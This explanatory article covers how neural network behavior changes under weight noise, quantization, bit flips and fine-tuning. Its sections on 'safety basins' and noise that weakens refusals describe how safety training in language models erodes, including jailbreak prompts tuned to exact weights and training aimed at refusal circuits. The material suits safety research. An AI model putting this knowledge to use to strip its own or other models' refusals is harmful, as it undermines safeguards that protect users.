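# How much neural network behavior changes under weight noise, quantization, merging and small fine-tunes

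## What mutational robustness means for a neural network

Mutational robustness is a term from evolutionary biology for how well an organism keeps its traits when its genes change. The rough counterpart to genes in a neural network is its weights, the numbers that together determine what the network does. People round these numbers, average them with the weights of other networks and train them further, and each of these operations produces a network with different weights. Researchers can measure how much the network's behavior changes as a result. The answer matters most for models that people copy and alter repeatedly, because small changes might add up.

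A network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output by passing it through layers of multiplication and addition, with the weights as the multipliers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them step by step in whatever direction lowers the loss, an error score. For a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Fine-tuning is further training of a working model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it, for example, to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

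In biology, the genotype is the inherited information and the phenotype is the organism's visible form and behavior. A mutation changes the genotype. It is neutral if it makes no difference to the trait or to fitness, and Motoo Kimura argued in 1968 that most of the mutations that accumulate in a population are effectively neutral. To measure robustness, experimenters make many mutants and count how many keep the trait. The results vary a lot. The proteins tested so far tolerate about two thirds of mutations, viruses only 20 to 40%, and in the worm *C. elegans* more than 95% of single-letter changes to the DNA have no detectable effect. (At high mutation rates selection can favor a lower but broader fitness peak over a tall narrow one, which biologists call survival of the flattest.)

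An exact definition of robustness needs a tolerance, since no two measurements of fitness agree perfectly. *Augmenting Biological Fitness Prediction Benchmarks with Landscapes Features from GraphFLA* (2025) counts a mutation as neutral if it changes fitness by less than a set amount, and defines robustness as the fraction of a genotype's one-mutation neighbors that are neutral. *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones by reaching their top growth rate* (2012) treats the fraction of neutral neighbors as the probability that a mutation is neutral.

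### A definition for networks

The probability version carries over to networks. Write θ for the original weights, laid out as one long vector, and δ for the difference between a copy's weights and the original's. Let B be some measured behavior, such as the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. Then robustness is

R = Pr( |B(θ + δ) − B(θ)| ≤ ε ), with δ drawn from a stated kind of change,

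where ε is the tolerance. Suppose someone makes 1,000 copies of a model, adds fresh random noise to each, and finds that 930 of them have a refusal rate within two points of the original's. For that behavior, that noise and that tolerance, the model's robustness is about 0.93.

A model's robustness depends on the behavior B being measured, the kind of change made to the weights, and the size of that change. A model could score near 1 for grammar and far lower for refusals, or near 1 for noise and near 0 for fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance.

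The relative size of a change is the length of δ divided by the length of θ, where length is the square root of the sum of squares. This allows comparison across models. If a typical weight is about 0.02 and the noise added to each weight is typically 0.0002, the relative size is 1%, however many weights the model has. Relative size ignores the direction of the change, which can matter more, because the curvature of the loss makes it rise much faster along some directions than along others.

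The kinds of change differ mainly in what determines their direction. Random noise is undirected. In rounding, the original weights and the grid of permitted values determine every entry of δ, without aiming for any particular change in behavior. Fine-tuning is directed, because training selects δ for its effect on behavior. Merging is closer to fine-tuning than to noise, since it moves the weights toward those of another trained model.

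Rounding fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because a fixed rounding recipe yields exactly one δ and the probability can only be 0 or 1. Some recipes do involve chance, because engineers calibrate the rounding on a random sample of text. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, ran two common 4-bit methods on five such samples. In 5 of 8 comparisons, changing the sample reversed which method scored better. More often, researchers keep the one δ and average over questions, reporting the share of answers that stayed the same.

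There is some evidence that structure matters less than one might guess. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 copies of 19 open models, altered by random noise, several kinds of rounding, pruning (setting weights to zero) and other methods. For a given model and text, two alterations that shifted the predicted probabilities by the same amount changed nearly the same number of top choices (within 5.5%), whichever methods were used. The comparison matches alterations by their effect on the outputs, so it doesn't show whether noise and rounding of equal relative size do equal damage. The study did not include fine-tuning.

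### Exact copies and lossy ones

Copying is a source of mutations in organisms, but copying a model file normally reproduces every bit. People usually check this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that would almost certainly differ if even one bit had changed. Felicio loaded one of the 19 models from a public mirror and could treat it as the official release because the SHA-256 hashes of the weight files matched. Download tools automate this check. For example, docs.rs' *hf-fetch-model 0.10.1* has a function that re-checks the hashes of downloaded files against the records of Hugging Face, a large public repository of models.

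Compression can be exact too. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, describe DFloat11, a format that shrinks language models by about 30% and keeps their outputs bit-for-bit identical. BFloat16, the usual 16-bit format for weights, uses 8 bits for each weight's exponent (roughly, its order of magnitude), but real models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, and a few of those account for most weights. DFloat11 saves space without losing information by giving the common exponents shorter codes. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other bit-exact methods and notes that they need more bits per weight than its own approach.

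People accept lossy copies because exact copies are so large. Llama-3.1-405B, with 405 billion weights, takes about 810 GB at 16 bits each, and saving 30% still leaves about 570 GB. Rounding to about 4 bits saves far more, and it shrank one 27-billion-weight model from 54 GB to under 17 GB. The mutations that matter for models come from lossy steps such as conversion to fewer bits, pruning, merging and further training.

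Even so, identical weights can produce different behavior. Computers round intermediate results, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, which depends on the hardware and on how many requests the machine processes together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models under 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size, always taking the most probable next token. On problems from a 2024 math competition, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. With 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared. Biologists similarly distinguish mutational robustness from environmental robustness, an organism's ability to keep functioning when its surroundings change.

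A fair measurement of a mutation's effect has to subtract this background. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured both the background and the effect of rounding for two models that choose one option from a fixed set, using the same 2,400 decisions throughout. Restarting the server, switching software or changing the batch size, without changing the weights, altered between 0 and 0.92% of decisions. Rounding the weights to 8 bits altered 0.88 to 2.12%, and rounding to 4 bits altered 3.50 to 5.79%. The effect of 4-bit rounding is therefore well above the background, while the smallest effect of 8-bit rounding is close to the top of the background range.

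### Measuring a change in behavior

Loss is the most general and least specific measure of how an altered copy performs. Benchmark accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right, is easier to interpret. The common measure for safety training is the refusal rate. All three are totals or averages over many items, so they can stay the same while individual items change. Two further measures distinguish changes in individual items from changes in the overall rate. A flip is a single answer or decision that differs between a model and its altered copy. The net shift is the change in the overall rate after flips in both directions cancel.

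An invented example makes the difference plain. Someone sends 100 borderline requests to a model and to its altered copy:

| | Copy refuses | Copy answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original refuses | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Original answers | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Both models refuse 50 of the 100 requests, so the net shift is zero, but 10 decisions flipped. The copy answers five requests that the original refused, and the reverse happened for five others. The table doesn't show which five requests the copy newly answers, and they could be the five most dangerous ones.

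Compressed models often score about the same as their originals while getting different questions right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models. Across six rounding schemes and seven tasks, accuracy stayed within 2 points of the original's while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Singh collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original and found a median of 12% of items flipped, against a median net change of 2.2 points. In 145 of them the two scores were equal, but the median share of flipped items was still 7.2%. In the most extreme of these, on a test of only 198 questions, 17.17% of answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right.

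The same pattern appears outside tests of knowledge. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 to 21% of responses flipped on some bias tests with no significant change in the overall score. For image classifiers, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) reports that the 8-bit conversions that preserved accuracy still flipped 2.4 to 4.1% of decisions.

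Changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel. Dutta and colleagues say this is because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers. The gap in probability between the top two options is smaller for those answers, so a small disturbance more easily swaps them. Otherwise, a random disturbance should spoil more answers than it corrects, since most models start with more right answers than wrong ones and a multiple-choice question has several wrong options. In one 70-billion-weight model, 4-bit rounding changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, it has roughly a one-in-three chance or better of becoming right.

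Published flip rates are not all comparable because papers count different kinds of changes. Dutta and colleagues leave out changes from one wrong answer to another, and including them would raise their multiple-choice figures by 20 to 40%. Blagojevich and Sunderland count any change in the top option, and Felicio counts changes in the most probable next token at each position in a text.

A test also needs more questions when more answers flip between right and wrong. If a copy flips 10% of answers, then even when its true accuracy equals the original's, a standard equivalence test needs about 1,550 questions, by the formula in Singh, to have an 80% chance of confirming that the two accuracies are within two points. Many evaluations have fewer questions.

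The right measure depends on the use. Someone who replaces a product's model with a compressed version wants few flips. The net shift is probably the better guide to whether goals drift over a long series of copies, because a small shift in the same direction at every copy would accumulate, while flips that cancel leave a copy refusing about as often as before.

### The precedent in software

Ordinary computer programs are the closest case to neural networks that researchers have measured with the biological concept in mind. In *Software Mutational Robustness*, Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012) defined a program's mutational robustness as the fraction of random edits to its code after which it still compiles and passes all its tests. They tested 22 programs, including the compression tool bzip2 and the search tool grep, with three kinds of edit: copying a piece of code to another place,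 deleting a piece, and swapping two pieces. For each program they made at least 200 variants with each kind of edit, both in the source code and in the lower-level assembly code. They edited only code that the tests run, since an edit anywhere else would pass trivially.

On average, 36.8% of the edits were neutral, and no program fell below 21.2%. This was surprising because software is widely thought to break after even small changes.

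Lax tests can inflate measured robustness. When bubble sort only had to compile and run without crashing, 84.8% of edits passed, against about 26% with the proper tests. But four small sorting programs still averaged 26.7% with tests that exercised every line. Schulte and colleagues also checked 35 neutral variants of bubble sort by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. At least 29 of them behaved differently from the original while running, for example by doing redundant work or spacing the output differently. Measured robustness also depends on the choice of edits, and Schulte and colleagues acknowledge that a competent programmer could probably design edits to produce any level desired. A neural network's measured robustness depends on the tests and the choice of edits in the same way.

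Neutral edits can also accumulate. Schulte and colleagues repeatedly applied random edits to another sorting program of under 200 lines, discarding every variant that failed, until they had 100 working versions that were each 250 edits away from the original. Further edits were less likely to break these versions than the original.

### Where the analogy is loose

DNA and program code are discrete, so an experimenter can in principle try every one-letter mutant of a gene. A network's weights are, for practical purposes, continuous, so the network has no natural list of neighbors, and almost any change to the weights moves the output probabilities at least a little. Strictly neutral changes are therefore rare when neutrality is judged by probabilities. They are more common when it is judged by decisions, because the top choice changes only when the disturbance exceeds the gap between the top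 two options. The definition for networks therefore needs both a tolerance and a stated size of weight change. A typical mutation in an organism also alters only a tiny part of the genome, while rounding a model alters nearly every weight at once.

The larger difference is that someone chooses most changes to models, while mutations in organisms arise without regard to whether they help. A developer who fine-tunes a model wants a particular change in behavior, and an engineer who compresses one usually tests the result and discards versions that score badly. Because of this selection, measurements on released models probably overstate how well networks tolerate arbitrary changes of the same size. Everyone who downloads the same 4-bit file also gets the same δ, whereas siblings each carry new mutations of their own.

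## Random noise and isolated errors in the weights

Random noise is the simplest change to the weights to study, because it is unrelated to anything the model does. The experiment is similar in most papers. Researchers draw a random number for every weight from a bell curve centered on zero, and together these numbers define a direction in weight space. They scale the numbers, add them to the weights and measure the model's behavior again. Repeating this at increasing scales shows how far the weights can move in that direction before the model's behavior changes.

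There are two common ways to set the scale of the noise. The first uses the same standard deviation, σ, for every weight. With n weights, the noise vector δ then has a length of about σ√n. For a model with 7 billion weights, √n is about 84,000, so σ = 0.001 gives a δ of length about 84. If a typical weight is about 0.02, the noise is about 5% of the weight's size.

The second scales the noise layer by layer. Write dᵢ for the part of the random direction that falls in layer i and θᵢ for that layer's weights, with double bars for length. The noise is then

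δᵢ = α · (dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖.

When noise is scaled to change each layer's weights by a fraction α of their norm, the relative size of the whole change is also α. Noise with the same standard deviation σ in every layer disturbs layers with small weights proportionally more, so results on the two scales are hard to compare.

Two random directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular. In n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them typically has a magnitude of about √(2/(πn)), or roughly 1 in 100,000 for 7 billion weights. A random direction therefore has almost no component along any particular direction. For the same reason, different random directions tend to give similar results, so researchers need to test only a few.

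### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced the term "safety basin" in *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (2024). They took four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) and moved each model's weights along random directions, scaled layer by layer. At each step they sent the model 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases.

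Near the original weights, all four models refused about as often as before. Beyond a certain distance, refusals disappeared almost at once. The basin is the region within that distance. Its width differed between models, and the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 had a wider basin than the 7-billion-weight version.

Sample replies from the smaller Llama 2 show that the model can lose its refusals while staying competent, or the reverse, before its output breaks down. At α = −0.25, it correctly solved a word problem about a company's software spending, but it also started writing a guide to making computer viruses, which the original model had refused to write. At α = +0.25, it refused the virus request but failed the word problem. At α = ±0.5, it produced gibberish.

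Gibberish contains no stock refusal phrases, so phrase-matching counts a broken model as a compliant one. Some of the step must come from this miscounting, but it can't explain all of it, because the perplexity of the smaller Llama 2 stayed low until α was beyond about 0.4. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) Peng and colleagues also found a basin when they used a different set of requests, and again when they replaced phrase-matching with a classifier trained to spot unsafe replies.

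To put a number on the basin they defined a score called VISAGE. Let S(α) be the percentage of harmful requests that the model complies with after a move of size α. Then

VISAGE = average of 100 − S(α), for α drawn evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, subject to S(α) < 100.

A higher score is safer. They averaged it over three random directions, having found that three gave nearly the same answer as eight.

Read literally, the condition at the end drops every point at which the model refuses nothing, so the score measures the basin's depth more than its width. A model that refuses everything out to α = 0.2 and nothing beyond scores 100 with the condition and 40 without it. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave a measure of width to future work. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) treats VISAGE as a measure of the basin's volume. It uses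 100 directions and a range of α chosen separately for each model, so its scores aren't comparable with those of Peng and colleagues.

VISAGE detects differences that ordinary testing misses. The four unaltered models looked nearly identical when tested on a larger set of 520 harmful requests, complying with between 0.19% and 2.5% of them, but their VISAGE scores ranged from the 70s for Vicuna to 90 for Llama 3. The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the system prompt lowered an early Mistral model's score from 74 to 21, and replacing it with Llama 2's safety-minded one raised the score to 86. The weights were the same each time, so a measurement of how robust refusals are has to specify the system prompt.

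Small changes to the weights can stop some jailbreaks from working. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, and attackers can optimize one against an exact set of weights. Peng and colleagues tried six such prompts on Llama 2. Four worked on the original weights, and noticeably fewer worked at some nearby points in weight space. Six prompts is a tiny sample, but the result makes sense because attackers had optimized the prompts for the original weights.

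Peng and colleagues say capability peaks at the original weights and declines gradually, in contrast to the sharp edge for refusals. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one model, one random direction and three subjects (abstract algebra, US history and US foreign policy) from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In two of the three subjects, the model scored slightly higher with some noise than at its original weights.

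### Basins for knowledge, math and code

A year later, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* that capabilities have basins too. They added noise with a single σ to chat versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured general knowledge (MMLU), school math problems, short programming tasks and refusals of AdvBench requests.

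For Qwen2.5-7B, the refusal score stayed at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001. Math stayed at 0.84 and knowledge at 0.76 up to 0.0015. Coding was less tidy:

| σ | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

As the noise grows, scores on code stay flat at first, then fall gradually, then collapse. Chen and colleagues write that scores within the basins are "literally unchanged", which is true of the inner part, but for code the edge is less sharp than this suggests.

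Basin width varied by model and skill. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal basin was about as wide as the one for general knowledge, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the refusal basin was the narrowest. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 had wider basins. The version with 0.5 billion weights had no real basin, and its scores declined as the noise grew. The 32-billion-weight version had a basin nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's.

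A few random directions can't represent all of them, so Chen and colleagues ran a statistical test on refusals in Qwen2.5-7B. Each trial adds fresh noise to the weights and checks whether the noisy copy's refusal score is as good as the original's. From the number of passes in 100,000 trials, a standard method (the Clopper–Pearson bound) gives a lower bound on the true pass rate. For example, 90,300 passes would put the true rate above 90% with 99% confidence. At that confidence level, they found that more than 90% of random directions leave the refusal score intact at σ = 0.01, and more than 65% at σ = 0.02. By the definition given earlier, the model's mutational robustness for refusal is above 0.9 at σ = 0.01, with a tolerance of zero.

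The percentages may be right, but the values of σ are doubtful. In the raw scores for the same model, refusals are unchanged only up to σ = 0.001, and coding has already collapsed by σ = 0.006. A related value appears as 0.003 in the main text and 0.03 in the appendix. A tenfold error would explain both discrepancies. If so, the 90% figure belongs to σ = 0.001 and the 65% figure to σ = 0.002.

### Why the two papers disagree about capability

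Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of measure. They say Peng and colleagues scored capability by likelihood, the probability the model gives to the right answer. Chen and colleagues had the model write out an answer and marked it right or wrong. When they scored Qwen2.5-7B by likelihood instead, their own curve became smooth.

Noise can lower a model's likelihood scores without changing its answers, because an answer changes only when another option overtakes the top one, while likelihood changes with any shift in the right token's probability. If noise lowers that probability from 0.80 to 0.55, the log-likelihood drops from −0.22 to −0.60, but the answer is still correct.

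This alone doesn't make an average flat, because accuracy over the whole test would still fall gradually if different questions flipped at evenly spread noise levels. A flat average means either that few questions are close to flipping or that flips in opposite directions cancel out. Cancellation can't explain a flat refusal score, because the score started at 1 and any flip would have lowered it. Some flips could have cancelled out in a math score that stays at 0.84.

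Chen and colleagues argue that the basin reflects more than a threshold on each token. Inside the basin, the noisy model often phrased its solution differently but still reached the right final answer. They always took the most probable token, so the noise had changed which token was most probable at some steps.

The choice of measure probably explains most, but not all, of the disagreement. The smallest Qwen model declined smoothly on the same right-or-wrong tests, and the 7-billion-weight model showed some gradual decline in coding. The two papers also scaled their noise differently. Whether capability drops suddenly as noise increases seems to depend on the model's size and the task as well as on the scoring.

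### The worst direction

Testing random directions gives little information about the most harmful one. To find that direction, Chen and colleagues ran training in reverse, adjusting δ step by step to raise the loss while keeping its length equal to that of a typical random direction. Along the direction they found, every score in every model collapsed at the smallest step they tested. The basin therefore has a steep edge very close to the original weights, in a direction that random noise almost never takes.

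Both findings can be true because noise with standard deviation σ on each of n weights has a total length of about σ√n, but its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about σ. For Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003, the total length is about 250 and the component along the worst direction is about 0.003. Surviving such noise therefore shows that the model tolerates a step of about 0.003 in the worst direction, but doesn't show whether it would tolerate a step of 250 that way.

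A theorem in the same paper makes this precise. Suppose that a model's score, averaged over noise of size σ, is p. Then after any further move of length L, in whatever direction, the average score under the same noise is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − L/σ ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. With p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score falls to one half once L reaches 0.0038. So the guarantee covers a distance about 65,000 times shorter than the random moves on which it rests. (It also applies to the average over noisy copies, and not to the original model.) Even the shortest fine-tuning run that Chen and colleagues measured moved the weights by 0.071, well outside the guarantee, as they acknowledge. Fine-tuning directions lie between the random and the worst.

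The basins are real, but they are evidence only about random changes to the weights. A random change can be much larger than a typical fine-tuning update and still leave behavior unchanged.

### Noise that weakens refusals

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results on noise and safety training in *Aligned but Fragile*. They added noise to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how often it complied with harmful requests, using three graders: the HarmBench test's classifier, the Llama Guard 3 classifier, and a check for standard refusal openings.

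| Noise level | Perplexity | General tasks, accuracy | Complies: HarmBench | Complies: Llama Guard 3 | Complies: refusal openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

All three graders recorded more compliance at every step, and there is no flat region followed by a drop. How this fits with the basins depends on how big the noise was, and the paper doesn't give the unit of σ. It can't be the raw scale of the weights, since noise of size 1 would drown weights of around 0.02. (If the unit were thousandths, the noise would cover about the same range as in Chen and colleagues' experiments.)

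The effect on perplexity is a better guide, and by that standard the noise is not small. At σ = 1 it harmed text prediction more than rounding the same model's weights to 4 bits, which raised perplexity to 9.0. At σ = 2 perplexity was two and a half times the original. A model in that state has become somewhat worse at everything, including refusing. "Fragile" seems a little strong for a rise of 3 or 4 points at a noise level that also lowered general task scores by 3 points.

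The results for a second model, Qwen2-7B, depended on the grader. At σ = 2, compliance rose by about 8 points according to Llama Guard 3 and 7 according to refusal openings, but fell by 5 according to the HarmBench classifier. Graders can disagree widely once a model starts to break down. In an extreme case from the same paper, rounding both the weights and the intermediate results to 4 bits broke Qwen2-7B completely, raising its perplexity above 3,000. Compliance was then 100% according to the check for refusal openings and 0% according to the HarmBench classifier. Showing that noise "removes refusals" therefore requires a grader that distinguishes harmful answers from nonsense.

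Still, the Llama result matters for the question of drift because the change is toward compliance. On knowledge tests, flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right nearly cancel. But refusal rates for plainly harmful requests start close to 100%, so almost all the flips are from refusal to compliance. Even noise that favors neither outcome will therefore make such a model comply more often.

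### What one flipped bit does

Noise changes every weight slightly, while a hardware error can change a single weight enormously. High-energy particles and aging chips occasionally flip a stored bit, and the effect depends on which bit flips.

Computers store a weight in a binary version of scientific notation:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(E − b) × (1 + f).

Here s is the sign bit, E is a whole number stored in the exponent bits, b is a fixed offset, and f is a fraction between 0 and 1 stored in the mantissa bits. Two 16-bit formats are common. Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and an offset of 15, and BFloat16 has 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and an offset of 127.

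Take a weight of 0.01953125, which is 1.25 × 2⁻⁶. Its exponent field holds 9 in float16 (01001 in binary) and 121 in BFloat16 (01111001). Flipping one bit gives:

| Flipped bit | New value in float16 | New value in BFloat16 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | −0.0195 | −0.0195 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01955 | 0.01965 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.0273 | 0.0273 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0098 | 0.0098 |
| Highest exponent bit | 1,280 | 6.6 × 10³⁶ |

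Most of these changes are trivial. In a model with 7 billion weights of about this size, the whole weight vector has a length of roughly 1,700, and flipping the sign of one weight moves the vector by 0.002% of that length. Flipping the top exponent bit of one weight in float16 moves it by about 77%. In both formats that bit is 0 for every number between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all weights, so flipping it nearly always makes the weight huge.

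Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, tested three models with 4 to 9 billion weights on 13 benchmarks. In each trial they flipped one randomly chosen bit, either in a weight or in an intermediate result. Flipping a bit in a weight while the model was processing its prompt lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points on the nine multiple-choice tests, averaged over the models, and by 1.7 to 4.2 points on the four math and coding tests. Long answers are affected more because the corrupted weight is used to compute every token.

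Most errors do almost no damage and a few are disastrous, even when the average loss is only a point or two. Huang and colleagues tested this by flipping chosen bits in the intermediate results of one model, Phi-3.5-mini, on a set of yes-or-no questions. Its normal accuracy was 84.0%. Flipping the top exponent bit cut that to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. A random flip hits the top exponent bit one time in 16, so the 21-point loss from that bit adds about 1.3 points to the average. Random flips lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, so nearly all of the average damage can come from one bit position.

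The likely damage from a bit error depends on the number format. Huang and colleagues rank rounded integers as the most resistant, followed by float16 and 32-bit numbers, with BFloat16 last because its long exponent allows the largest jumps. An integer code has no exponent, so a flipped bit can't send the value beyond a fixed range. Compressing a model to save memory may therefore make it slightly safer from bit errors.

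Flipping two bits in the same weight lowered accuracy more than flipping one. For Phi-3.5-mini, average accuracy over the 13 benchmarks was 65.5% without errors, 64.0% with one flip and 61.9% with two. The mixture-of-experts version of Phi lost 0.7 points on a science test, compared with 1.4 for the ordinary version. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, so a flipped bit often sits in a part that isn't being used. But the router, the small component that selects the subnetworks, was very sensitive to errors, and a single one could send tokens to the wrong subnetworks.

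Errors also changed behavior in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. After a flip, the DeepSeek model sometimes switched from English to Chinese, the other main language of its training data.

Many memory chips carry error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair a single flipped bit. *ReaLM* (2025) assumes these codes work well enough to ignore errors in stored weights, and studies only errors in computation. Huang and colleagues point out that not every graphics chip has full protection. Even so, reloading the model removes a flip in working memory, and a hash check would detect one in a saved file. Such bit errors are therefore unlikely to cause lasting differences between copies of a model.

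### A few weights that matter far more than the rest

So far the damage has depended on how far a weight moves. In some models it also depends heavily on which weight moves. In 2025 Yu and colleagues reported that certain models contain "super weights", single weights whose removal ruins the model. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the experiment by setting the weights at those published positions to zero:

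| Model | Weights set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy on science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.1 | 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.6 | 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.5 | 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.1 | infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.4 | infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Guessing would score about 25% on these questions. One weight out of 7 billion was enough to reduce Mistral-7B to that.

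Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for sudden spikes in a model's intermediate values. Subramanian and colleagues had no published positions for five more models, so they zeroed the two largest weights in each instead, which had no effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal. That may be true, but the test can't establish it, because the five models might have critical weights elsewhere. Size is evidently a poor way to find super weights, since the largest weights in one of the unaffected models were bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

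Where super weights exist, they seem to be a fixed feature of the model. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes on all 1,000 text samples that Subramanian and colleagues tested. Most of the large weights are in matrices called down-projections, which compress a layer's wide internal results back to the model's normal width. Huang and colleagues found that these matrices were also the most vulnerable to computing errors in other models.

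Models with super weights can survive noise in every weight at once because the noise barely changes the super weights. The largest weights in OLMo-1B are about 0.8, so noise with σ = 0.001 changes such a weight by around a tenth of a percent, while zeroing it changes it by 100%. A random bit flip will almost never hit one of two critical weights among billions.

Training can easily produce harmful changes in a small number of weights. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B, accuracy fell from 61% to chance, and training up to 8,192 of the largest weights gave the same result. The trained weights had changed by only about 8% on average. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same matrices instead raised accuracy to 64%.

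Refusals also depend on some parts of a network more than others, though nobody has traced them to a handful of weights. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes copying weight matrices from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. Copying the MLP matrices, which process each token separately, restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as copying the attention matrices, which carry information between tokens. The blocks also interacted, and copying a well-chosen subset could work better than copying all of them.

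In *SafeEvo* (2026), training only the weights in a previously identified "refusal circuit" left Llama-3-8B complying with 5.5% of harmful requests, compared with 20.3% after training the same number of random weights. The gap was smaller but in the same direction for a Qwen and a Mistral model. Random noise doesn't tend to concentrate on such a circuit, but further training can, even when it changes the weights much less than the noise does.

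## Flat minima and the curvature of the loss

A model can keep working after a large random change to its weights but fail after a much smaller change in the worst direction, because the loss rises steeply along a few directions in weight space and hardly at all along most of the others. The curvature of the loss measures this difference. Researchers have also long debated whether networks in flat regions, where the curvature is low, do better on data they haven't seen.

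### The Hessian

Near a minimum, a graph of the loss against a single weight looks like a parabola, so moving the weight by δ from the minimum raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is the curvature (the second derivative). With h = 100, a move of 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. With h = 0.01, the same move raises it by one ten-thousandth as much.

With many weights, changes can also interact, since moving two weights together may do more or less harm than moving each alone. The Hessian, written H, is a table of all these curvatures. For a network with d weights it has d rows and d columns. The diagonal entry Hᵢᵢ is the curvature along weight i, and the entry Hᵢⱼ is the interaction between weights i and j. For a small change δ,

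L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ,

where L is the loss and gᵢ is its slope along weight i. At a minimum every slope is zero.

There are always d perpendicular directions that don't interact with each other. The curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of H, and the full list of eigenvalues is its spectrum. The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the curvature along the steepest direction. The sum of the eigenvalues is called the trace, or Tr H, and equals the sum of H's diagonal entries.

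Now suppose the noise on each weight is independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The slope terms average out to zero. So do the interaction terms, because δᵢ and δⱼ are as likely to have opposite signs as matching ones. Only the diagonal terms remain, and the average of each δᵢ² is σ². The average rise in loss is therefore

(σ²/2) · Tr H.

The same noise has a length of about σ√d. From a minimum, a step of that length straight along the steepest direction raises the loss by

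½ · (σ√d)² · λmax = (dσ²/2) · λmax.

A weight change in the steepest direction raises the loss more than random noise of the same size, by a factor of λmax divided by the average curvature, Tr H / d. This is why *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) describes the trace as a measure of expected damage and the largest eigenvalue, λmax, as a measure of worst-case damage.

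For example, let d = 1,000,000, the average curvature 0.01, λmax = 100 and σ = 0.001. The trace is 10,000, so random noise, which has a length of about 1, raises the loss by about 0.005. By the formula, a step of length 1 along the steepest direction raises the loss by 50. A language model that guesses evenly among 100,000 tokens has a loss of only 11.5, so 50 is far outside the range where the parabola is accurate, though such a step would ruin the model. A step of length 0.01 in that direction raises the loss by about 0.005, as much as the random noise does.

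Random noise also moves the weights along the steepest direction, but only by about 0.001, which adds 0.00005 to the loss. If no curvature is negative, at most 100 of the million directions can have a curvature of 100, because the curvatures of those 100 would add up to the whole trace.

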